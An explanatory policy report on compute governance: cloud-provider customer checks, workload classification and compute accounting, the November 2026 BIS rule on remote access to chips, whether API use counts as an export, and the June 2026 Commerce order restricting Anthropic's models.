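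Identity details are easier to fake than the other data a provider holds. A customer can hide behind a shell company, give a false address or disguise its location online. Heim and colleagues add that in 2024 one website claimed to use AI to produce convincing pictures of fake identity documents. They suggest checking the largest customers the way banks check risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

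### Telling training from inference

A customer's name doesn't reveal what it is doing with the machines. Workload classification means inferring from usage data whether a job is training, inference or something else. Heim and colleagues sort the possible evidence into five kinds:

| Data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Often |
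| Billing data | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| Machine data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | Unclear |

Training and inference produce different patterns of chip use and network traffic. A large training run keeps thousands of closely connected chips almost constantly busy. The chips exchange updates to the weights at regular intervals, and little traffic leaves the cluster. Inference can run on many small groups of chips in different data centres. It sends a steady stream of data to many outside addresses, and it often slows at night, when fewer people use the model.

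To use these differences, a provider would list the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model. It would run sample jobs on that hardware, label them, and use the results to set simple limits or train a classifier. Customers renting the hardware would declare their intended use. The provider would compare each declaration with the classifier's result and investigate unclear cases.

Six compute providers indicated in interviews with Heim and colleagues that companies often already collect this kind of data to improve their services. Amazon's cloud business also detects customers who mine cryptocurrency, according to Heim and Egan, so some classification is already in commercial use.

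The evidence that classifiers could identify frontier training is weaker. In one study cited by Heim and colleagues, a classifier distinguished AI jobs across ten model architectures with 95 per cent accuracy, but identifying an architecture differs from telling training from inference. Researchers in such studies also ran most of the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, and real customers' jobs would vary more.

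Even 95 per cent accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider examines 1,000 large jobs, five of which are unreported frontier training runs. At a 5 per cent error rate, it would flag about 50 harmless jobs, ten times the number of real violations. A provider could follow up 50 cases with a phone call, but it shouldn't report them straight to a regulator as violations.

Changes in training methods make workloads harder to classify. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, so it may not show the constant activity and regular exchanges of other training. The lack of outside traffic would still suggest training. Heim and colleagues expected new algorithms and hardware to change the traces that workloads leave, and they say providers would have to keep updating their classifiers.

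A customer could also disguise a job by sending false traffic to outside networks, using unusual number formats or leaving its chips partly idle. These methods all waste computing time, and Heim and colleagues suggest that the waste could make many of them too expensive for a training run that already costs tens of millions of dollars. This would probably deter a company more than a government, which may care less about the price.

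Usage data can't show some things, such as whether a developer ran a particular safety test or trained on biological sequences. Confidential computing might make it possible to check these without exposing the customer's files. The chip runs the job in a sealed area that even the compute provider can't read, then produces a cryptographic statement about a fact the parties agreed to check. The H100 has hardware for this, but when Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested the method for this purpose in commercial use.

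### Counting a customer's compute

Compute accounting estimates how much compute a customer has used, regardless of the type of workload. The simplest method needs only billing data and an assumption about how much of the chips' capacity the customer used. A more exact method replaces that assumption with measurements, such as the chips' counts of the operations they perform, their memory traffic, or their power use.

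Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s and achieves 40 per cent of their peak speed:

10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.53 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

The alert at 50 per cent of the threshold would come after almost five months. The alert at 80 per cent would come nearly three months later and leave the provider about two months to finish its checks. The bill would also be hard to overlook. The run takes 70 million chip-hours, which costs $350 million at the $5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed. (Heim and Koessler's later estimate of $70 million implies a price closer to $1 an hour.)

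Heim and Egan calculate that a larger cluster of 48,000 H100s would finish the same run in 60 days, so only 12 days would remain after the second alert. But an order for that many chips would itself draw the provider's attention. In 2023, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed the largest clusters for a particular customer.

The total is only an upper limit on the compute behind any one model. Developers also use rented chips for experiments and failed attempts, and Egan and Heim estimate that the total may be two to four times the compute used in the final training run. A customer who has used 10²⁶ operations may therefore have used 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ of them in the final training run. The provider would have to ask the customer or classify the jobs to find out.

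### Splitting a job between providers

A customer can evade a limit on total computation by dividing the work among providers. Banks call a similar practice structuring, in which someone breaks a large payment into several small ones that don't require a report. A developer could train a model on 10,000 H100s at one company for 98 days, save the weights, and continue at a second company and then a third. Each company would count a third of 10²⁶ operations, too few to trigger its first alert.

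Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total. Each of the three companies would then see a cluster fast enough to reach the threshold within a year, and could begin its checks. Providers could also look for shared customers. Egan and Heim suggest doing this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that compares two lists and reveals only the names on both. American competition law may restrict such exchanges, so providers would want government guidance first.

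Heim and colleagues give another reason why splitting would be difficult. A new generation of frontier models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it. The argument holds only if the developer wants the whole tenfold increase. A developer who needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations could split the job between two providers. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, so a developer with similar methods might not need to split the job.

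Customers could also move to a country without such checks. Heim and colleagues propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The United States could reserve its best chips for countries that joined, though they acknowledge that this might harm American chipmakers. For customers in allied countries, American providers could report to the customer's own government, which might ease disputes over privacy.

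### When the customer is a model provider

The design largely does not cover models served through APIs, because Heim and colleagues exclude ready-made model services from their definition of a compute provider in a footnote. Egan and Heim set aside questions about inference compute.

The exclusion was reasonable for a scheme aimed at training. Someone who sends requests to a finished model can at most fine-tune it in the ways its provider allows. Checking the identities of millions of such users would be expensive and would find almost no frontier training runs. The company that trained the model would already have gone through the checks when it rented its chips. A narrow scope also protects privacy, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally protect information about individuals more strictly than about companies.

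Heim and colleagues cover large-scale inference but treat it as something the AI company does. A compute provider might check that the company has permission to deploy its model, or cut off a system that was spreading like a computer worm.

Of the compute provider's roles, security remains the most useful when the customer is a model provider with millions of users, because it helps the model provider keep control over access to the weights. But it does not stop a paying user from asking the model for help with a weapon or training another model on its answers.

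When a model provider rents machines for inference, the compute provider can still keep records on it and verify what it is doing, but can do little of either for the model provider's users. The compute provider can confirm which company is renting the machines, see that it is running inference and estimate the total amount. Suppose the 10,000 H100s in the example serve a model with 100 billion active parameters. At the same 40 per cent of peak speed, they could produce about 20,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each per second, or 1.7 billion a day. Someone who asked 1,000 dangerous questions in a day would use less than a millionth of that day's compute. The compute provider may see the internet addresses that receive the answers, but many of these belong to businesses that pass the answers on to their own customers.

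When a model is served through an API, the compute provider can still enforce rules by switching off the model provider's machines, but this cuts off every user because it can't exclude them individually. The threat of a shutdown might still be useful. A regulator could require model providers to check their own users, and have compute providers withdraw machines from any company that refused.

A cloud company could have the most control over individual users when it also sells access to models, as Amazon and Microsoft do with other developers' models. It then handles the API accounts as well as the machines, so it could keep records on individual users and close their accounts. The footnote leaves out this part of the business.

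### The American customer-identification proposal

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have made American infrastructure-as-a-service companies verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or held accounts. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services and allowed the government to restrict malicious users' access.

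The proposal combined requirements from two executive orders. Order 13984, from the last days of the first Trump administration, targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, so the identity checks would have applied whether or not a customer had any interest in AI. Order 14110 added reports on AI training. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a company would have had to report any transaction it knew, or had strong reason to believe, could result in a foreign customer training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses.

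Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists other burdens, including audits, government approval of each company's identification programme, and civil and criminal penalties. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* says the rule covered services where customers can run software "that is not predefined", so a company that only let customers send text to a ready-made model would probably have been exempt, as it is under the definition in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

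Heim and colleagues wanted to check only customers with enough compute for frontier AI, including American ones. The draft rule instead covered foreign customers of every size and no domestic customers. It also gave the government no clear power to stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later. Critics said the broad identity checks would do little against cyberattacks but would threaten privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive.

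The proposal seems to have stalled. President Trump revoked Order 14110, the source of the training reports, in January 2025. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, also calls it a draft. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security instead addressed remote access through its new licence requirement for data centres.

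### Privacy and the US Constitution

Lu argues that compute monitoring in the United States could violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches, and the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. The legal risk is greatest if the law requires compute providers to read their customers' files. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data so that the provider can't read it, and a rule requiring inspection might force these companies to build a way around the encryption.

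The Fourth Amendment restricts a private company only when it acts for the government. Lu compares compute monitoring with the law that requires online companies to report images of child sexual abuse when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned for the images voluntarily. By the same reasoning, a compute provider could report a training run it already knew about. But if the law made the provider search customers' data for dangerous models, which it has no business reason to do, a court might well treat the provider as a government agent.

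Customers must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what the government obtains, and they probably have none in their chip-hours and payments. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court found no such expectation in the telephone numbers people dial, because the telephone company records them for its own business. Lu thinks encrypted files deserve more protection, since encrypting a file is like locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that encryption is closer to translating a text into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Courts haven't settled the question, and they disagree about whether customers give up their privacy when they accept a company's terms of service.

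Under the First Amendment, the government can usually make companies disclose uncontroversial facts, such as the number of chips in a training run, if the burden is reasonable. Lu expects courts to apply more scrutiny to a rule, like the Commerce Department's, that makes companies report matters of judgement, such as whether a model could help a hacker.

Lu also argues that an order to write decryption software would be compelled speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and the order would make companies break their privacy promises. Apple's dispute with the FBI over a gunman's iPhone raised this issue in 2016, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the court resolved it. The speech argument is weaker than the one about searches, because many courts protect code that expresses ideas but not code that only performs a function.

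One reply is that compute providers rarely need to read customers' data. Heim and colleagues rely mainly on billing data and measurements of the machines, and Lu recommends limiting the rules to similar information. Billing data may well be enough for a rule that depends only on the amount of compute. In the example of 10,000 H100s, a provider could tell from billing data months in advance that a customer could reach 10²⁶ operations. Detailed measurements of individual machines are more sensitive, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some could expose details of a customer's data.

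Lu concedes that regulators learn less from billing data. The data can't show what a model is for or whether it is dangerous, and they reveal even less about what someone asked a model through an API. To find that out, a compute provider would have to read the confidential data of the model provider that rents its machines. Lu thinks courts are most likely to restrict this kind of search.

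## Licensing remote use of chips

Until late 2026, a cloud provider usually had no reason under American export law to turn away a customer it knew was a Chinese AI company. A company in Shanghai that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve such customers on a large scale.

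### Why renting was lawful

Export controls apply to things that cross a border, such as chips, software and technical information. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips would have required a licence.

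When a customer in Shanghai rents a server in Malaysia, the chips stay there. The customer sends code and data and gets back results, which may include the weights of a new model. Under the 2009 opinion, only the shipment of the chips to Malaysia mattered for licensing. BIS wasn't enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, so a buyer in Malaysia without a Chinese parent generally needed no licence for that shipment either. BIS had issued the opinion more than 13 years before it first controlled AI chips.

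A large business developed on this basis. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-east Asia. Such data centres could legally supply Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of their laws.

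By August 2026, US officials were mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Officials were also drafting a rule, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

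BIS may not accept that all of the operators' earlier business was lawful, so an operator that has already stopped serving Chinese customers can't be sure that BIS will ignore its old contracts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments as significant but contestable.

### What an operator has to check

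The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a condition on supplying advanced chips rather than declaring that renting them out is an export. Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, anyone who exports an advanced chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to a covered company. The quoted wording comes from BIS's introduction to the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (Because of a recent executive order, BIS calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Wiley thinks the rule narrows the 2009 position considerably without entirely overturning it.

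An operator can first check whether the rule covers its hardware. The rule applies to the advanced chips in 3A090, BIS's main category for AI processors, to the computers and servers that contain them, and to related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own controls. Export regulations normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS doesn't allow that exemption here, so an operator can't avoid the rule by buying foreign-assembled servers.

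The operator then has to find out who its customers are. The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS already used this test for companies that buy chips. It covers a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore but not a Singapore company's office in Beijing. A start-up that moved its headquarters and its parent company from Beijing to Singapore would seem to fall outside the rule, although BIS also expects operators to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in the embargoed countries.

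The reference to indirect access means that an operator must also consider resellers. If it rents machines to a Thai company and knows that the company rents them to Tencent, it is indirectly supplying Tencent. Not asking who the final customer is makes a poor defence, because "knowledge" in American export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable.

A licence is necessary only if the data centre provides covered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, the measure of chip speed used in the earlier controls. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 5,000 H100s. It rents 500 to a Shanghai company, 300 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, and the rest to companies with no links to embargoed countries:

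- 500 × 15,824 = 7.9 million TPP
- 300 × 15,824 = 4.7 million TPP

Neither customer exceeds the limit alone, but together they have 12.7 million TPP. BIS isn't entirely clear on whether to add the two totals, because its introduction refers to "an entity" in one part and "companies" in another. Since the limit is on "aggregate" TPP, adding them is safer. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies ask BIS about the aggregation method before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

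Spreading a customer across several buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the limit, because it also applies to "linked data centres", sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve covered companies separate from the rest. In a shared pool, it would be hard to show how much capacity those companies could access.

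An operator may need a licence years after its chips arrive. Export regulations treat a change in a chip's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the chip. If the Malaysian data centre later rents another 1,000 H100s to the Shanghai company, it needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. BIS is claiming lasting control over chips abroad, which Heim and Egan had seen as the advantage of renting chips over selling them. But BIS can't switch off a machine as a cloud provider can. It has to find out about the change and then punish someone for it.

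BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see, because it doesn't think they pose the same threat to national security. TikTok's local operations could benefit, according to Garekar. The exemption could be difficult to check, because a recommender and a chatbot can run on the same chips and both answer a steady stream of requests from outside the data centre. Methods for distinguishing training from inference would be little use for distinguishing these two kinds of inference, so the operator might have to trust what the customer declares.

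Operators that were already supplying covered companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If an existing customer keeps its machines, nobody exports a chip or changes its use, so BIS may have less power over the current service than over the operator's next order of chips. This may explain the odd penalty.

BIS will consider applications case by case. That is more lenient than its January 2026 policy on sales, which kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies buying chips for data centres outside China. On paper, such a company is now more likely to get permission to rent H100s in Malaysia than to own them there.

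American-owned companies are exempt from the new licence for chips going to Singapore and four other countries, but not from the remote-access requirement. An American company that supplies covered customers from Singapore is therefore subject to the same 12,000,000 TPP limit as a local competitor.

Foreign chip factories must already presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless there is evidence otherwise. In a separate part of the rule, BIS has reduced the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. This should make it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have them made abroad.

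### What 760 H100s can do

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

Dividing the limit by 16 gives the chips' total speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of this in training and run all year, they perform:

(7.5 × 10¹⁷) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

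For inference, suppose that they serve a model with 100 billion active parameters, which takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and achieve only 10 per cent of their peak speed:

(7.5 × 10¹⁷) × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 375,000 tokens per second, or about 32 billion a day

| What the chips do | Assumed share of peak speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train for a year | 40% | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 (3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 40% | About four and a half months |
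| Reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | 40% | Just over a year |
| Reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations | 40% | More than ten years |
| Serve a model with 100 billion active parameters | 10% | 32 billion tokens a day |
| Serve the same model more efficiently | 40% | 130 billion tokens a day |

The assumption of 10 per cent allows for the time that chips spend waiting for memory during inference. A provider that handles many requests together can do better, so the table also includes a higher figure. The inference calculations leave out the extra work of reading a long context. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double the operations in every row but leave the TPP unchanged.

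Thirty-two billion tokens a day is enough for 32 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or about 3,200 agent tasks if each task takes 500 calls of 20,000 tokens. A company can therefore run a moderately popular chatbot or a few thousand agents below the limit, but not a service for hundreds of millions of people.

A training-compute threshold would not restrict any of this inference, but section 744.24 limits capacity, so it applies at all times to any mix of training and inference. A Chinese company that rents 760 H100s to serve customers can't rent another 760 in the same data centre to train its next model unless the operator gets a licence. BIS seems to have intended this, since it wrote that it wanted to prevent the use of such computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

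A capacity limit also restricts short, intense jobs. A company that rented 100,000 H100s for a single day could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about a third of the EU's training threshold, but it would exceed the TPP limit 130 times over. A company that stays under the limit, however, can run chips indefinitely, because the limit doesn't count total operations.

The limit of 12 million TPP is low compared with earlier American rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in most countries obtain more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP, in a year without a licence. Executive Order 14110 required reports only on clusters more than 100 times as fast. Renting 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, would still cost about $33 million a year at the $5 per chip per hour that Heim and Egan assumed, and about $7 million at $1. An operator is unlikely to have many customers of this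 size without knowing who they are.

The limit applies to both training and inference, but a company could get around it more easily for inference, which is easier to divide among sites. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator stays below the limit, and together the 7,000 chips can serve about 300 billion tokens a day under the assumptions above. Each site can run its own copies of the model, whereas a single training run across all ten would need links that might make them count as linked data centres.

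The limit will also allow more over time unless BIS lowers it. Replacing the H100s with H200s would allow more inference at the same TPP, but better algorithms matter more. If efficiency improves about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a year of training at the limit in 2027 could produce a model that would have taken 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2026.

### Whether an API call counts as access

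A Singapore company might run a model on its own H100s and sell answers through an API to a company in Shanghai. The Shanghai company doesn't rent a machine or choose what runs on it, but the chips process its requests. BIS's phrase "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" does not make clear whether the Singapore company needs a licence.

The word "indirect" supports a broad reading, since someone who calls a model uses the chips through a service. BIS also included computing power provided "for" a covered company as well as "to" it. It worries about what companies might do by running models, such as developing weapons or planning cyberattacks, and an API customer could do these things without renting a chip. The exemption for recommenders gives this reading only limited support. BIS wouldn't have needed the exemption if inference were outside the rule, but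 a social media company may run a recommender on rented machines, so the exemption shows only that inference on rented machines is covered.

On the narrow reading, access to computing power means being able to run one's own programs on the chips. BIS has long held that letting a foreign customer use software on an American server is not an export, as long as the customer can't download it and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley concludes that the rule leaves part of this earlier position intact, so using a hosted model is plausibly still exempt. BIS's January 2026 policy on H200s also supports the narrow reading, because it restricted remote access to the chips and separately restricted remote access to "any algorithm trained on" them. If access to chips already included access to models, the second restriction would have added little.

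The broad reading also makes it hard to decide how many chips to count. A model provider usually serves all its customers from one pool of chips. If the pool has 10,000 H100s and BIS counted every chip a covered company could reach, a single Chinese subscriber would put the provider over the limit. If BIS counted only the share of chips used to serve covered customers, the provider would need a licence once those customers used about 32 billion tokens a day, assuming a model with 100 billion active parameters and chips running at 10 per cent of peak speed. Someone looking for dangerous information would use far fewer tokens than that, and a company that wanted a trillion tokens to train a rival model could buy them in about a month without reaching that limit.

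The narrow reading seems stronger, but a provider with a very large Chinese customer would be wise to ask BIS before relying on it. The answer for each arrangement appears to be:

| Arrangement above 12,000,000 TPP | Does it need a licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A Shanghai company rents machines in Malaysia to train a model | Yes |
| A Shanghai company rents machines in Malaysia to serve its own chatbot to the public | Yes |
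| A Singapore company serves a model to a Shanghai company through an API, from Singapore | Unclear |
| An American company serves a model to a Shanghai company through an API, from the United States | Apparently not, because the chips have not left the country |

The last row shows a limit on what the broad reading could achieve. BIS says it is targeting overseas data centres, and the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. An American model provider could avoid the licensing question by serving its Chinese customers from Virginia instead of Singapore, though replies would be slightly slower.

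The rule has a clearer effect when the Chinese company sells the API. It needs machines to serve its customers, and it can't get more than 12,000,000 TPP of them from a foreign data centre unless the operator has a licence. That could mean slower or more expensive answers for its users in Indonesia or Brazil, who aren't covered companies. But if the model's weights are public, an Indonesian company could run the model itself and serve as many people as its chips allow.

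### Reactions in Washington and Singapore

Supporters in Congress welcomed the rule at once. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it an important step in closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

Singapore's government was more guarded. Within hours of the announcement, two ministries said they were studying the details, talking to affected companies, and exploring with US authorities how Singapore companies could keep "trusted access" to chips. Garekar reports that data centres there will have to audit who directly or indirectly owns their clients, and that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. She also expects a two-tier market, because local operators now need licences to import chips while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt.

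It is too early to measure lost contracts or cancelled construction. Operators that already supply Chinese customers above the limit have until February to get a licence, and BIS may grant some. The effect on a data centre will depend on how much of its business comes from covered companies and whether other customers want the same machines. A shortage of chips elsewhere would make it easier to replace a Chinese tenant, but an operator that borrowed to build for one large customer could struggle to repay its debt.

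The first punishments came quickly, on 23 November, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-east Asian organisations to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. The list names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods, and BIS can use it against operators that ignore the new rule. The bureau has also threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives Singapore and Malaysia a reason to police their own data centres.

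### Doubts about enforcement

Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed listing the company for months although other officials wanted it to act. Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help with its own investigations into servers, despite repeated requests.

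The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce the rule, but it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. The rule can still be enforced, but enforcement will depend partly on whether BIS gives it the same priority as the officials who wrote it do.

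Operators hold most of the evidence BIS needs to enforce the limit. BIS can learn from export records where chips went, but not who is using them over a network. To show that a data centre has crossed the limit, it needs customer contracts, the ownership of each customer, and records of how many chips each one could use. An operator that could lose its best customer by asking about ownership has little reason to ask carefully. Shell companies and resellers would make the records harder to interpret. Cloud providers' billing data could supply much of this evidence, but section 744.24 relies on operators to investigate their customers and doesn't give BIS direct access to the data centre.

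The effect of successful enforcement is uncertain. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. If the United States enforced the limits on remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the gap in 2027 would double from 6-fold to 12-fold. By 2030, it could range from 5-fold to 17-fold, depending mainly on how many chips China makes for itself.

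If the United States instead let Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies, Rhodium Group expects the gap to peak at 7-fold in 2027 and fall to between 3- and 5-fold by 2030. It thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely. These estimates combine several measures, so they don't isolate the effect of the remote-access rule, but they suggest the rule could matter more in the next year or two than at the end of the decade.

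### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export-control law to remote access, so that BIS could require a licence when a foreign customer uses a controlled chip over a network. The House passed a version in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The House passed a new version in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

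BIS presented its November rule as a logical extension of existing controls, but a statute would give the rule a firmer legal basis. BIS would no longer have to find an export or a change of use before it could act, which would matter most for customers who have kept renting the same machines. Depending on its final wording, the statute could also apply to chips inside the United States, which section 744.24 appears not to cover. Whether it covered APIs would again depend on how it defined access. To settle that question, Congress would have to decide whether someone who sends text to a model is using the chip, the model or neither.

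## Deciding who may use a model through an API

The companies that serve AI models decide who may use them, while Congress has yet to settle whether sending text to a model counts as using a chip. The companies list the countries they will serve, ask some customers for identity documents, and limit certain capabilities to people they have vetted. Governments have mostly stayed out of these decisions. The main exception was in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreigners from using two of its models. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

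### What an access rule can depend on

A provider can decide who may use a model based on the user's country, who owns the user's company, the purpose of the work, or what the model can do. It can also serve anyone who pays. Most providers combine several of these tests, and each test produces different errors.

| The rule depends on | What the provider has to find out | Who may slip through | Who may lose out |
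|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Where the customer is | People who disguise their location or buy from a reseller | Harmless users in an excluded country |
| Ownership | Who owns the company, including through other companies | Shell companies and employees using personal accounts | Foreign subsidiaries doing ordinary business |
| Verified purpose | Who the customer is and what the work involves | Approved users who lie about their work | Independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them |
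| Capability of the model | What the model can do with and without its safeguards | People who get round the safeguards | Experts whose legitimate work looks dangerous |
| Nothing (open to all) | How to charge the customer | Anyone, until the provider closes the account | Nobody |

A provider can easily check which country a customer is in, because an account already comes with an internet address and usually a payment card. Checking what a customer will use the model for takes staff time, so a provider can do it for thousands of customers but hardly for hundreds of millions. This is a reason to apply the easy checks to everyone and reserve the laborious ones for access to the abilities that cause most concern.

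### Why using hosted software is generally not an export

American export law covers both shipments and "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. For example, showing a Chinese engineer in California the design of a controlled chip counts as exporting the design to China. In both shipments and deemed exports, the foreigner has to receive the technology itself.

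BIS hasn't normally treated a customer's use of software on an American server as an export, because the customer receives only the results. Companies have relied widely on its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS still had the opinions on its website in June 2026.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to language models. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

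The government could reply that a customer can use a model's answers to train a copy. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it with great effort. The comparison is legally fair, but in practice copying a model's abilities from its answers may be much easier than recovering source code.

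Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that a government might try to control:

- **Weights** fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But an API customer never receives them, so the control would mainly affect the provider's foreign employees.
- **Dangerous answers** might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The provider would have to recognise those answers and block them.
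- **Access to the running model** is the hardest to fit into export law, since foreigners have long used American software over the internet without a licence.

Sanctions law reaches a little further. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the US Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. But these sanctions rest on a different statute, which exempts "informational materials", and that exemption might cover a chatbot's answers.

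### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a few dozen organisations access to its Mythos model because it thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous for general release. In June it released Fable 5, essentially the same model with safeguards, to the public. Within days, the government had evidence that someone had bypassed the safeguards.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality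 in real time.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

The legal grounds were an odd fit for the order. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The other was a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality, whatever they were doing. Mayer Brown also notes that Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled item without identifying the controlled products it supposedly provided the technology for.

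On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the public had been without access for 18 days.

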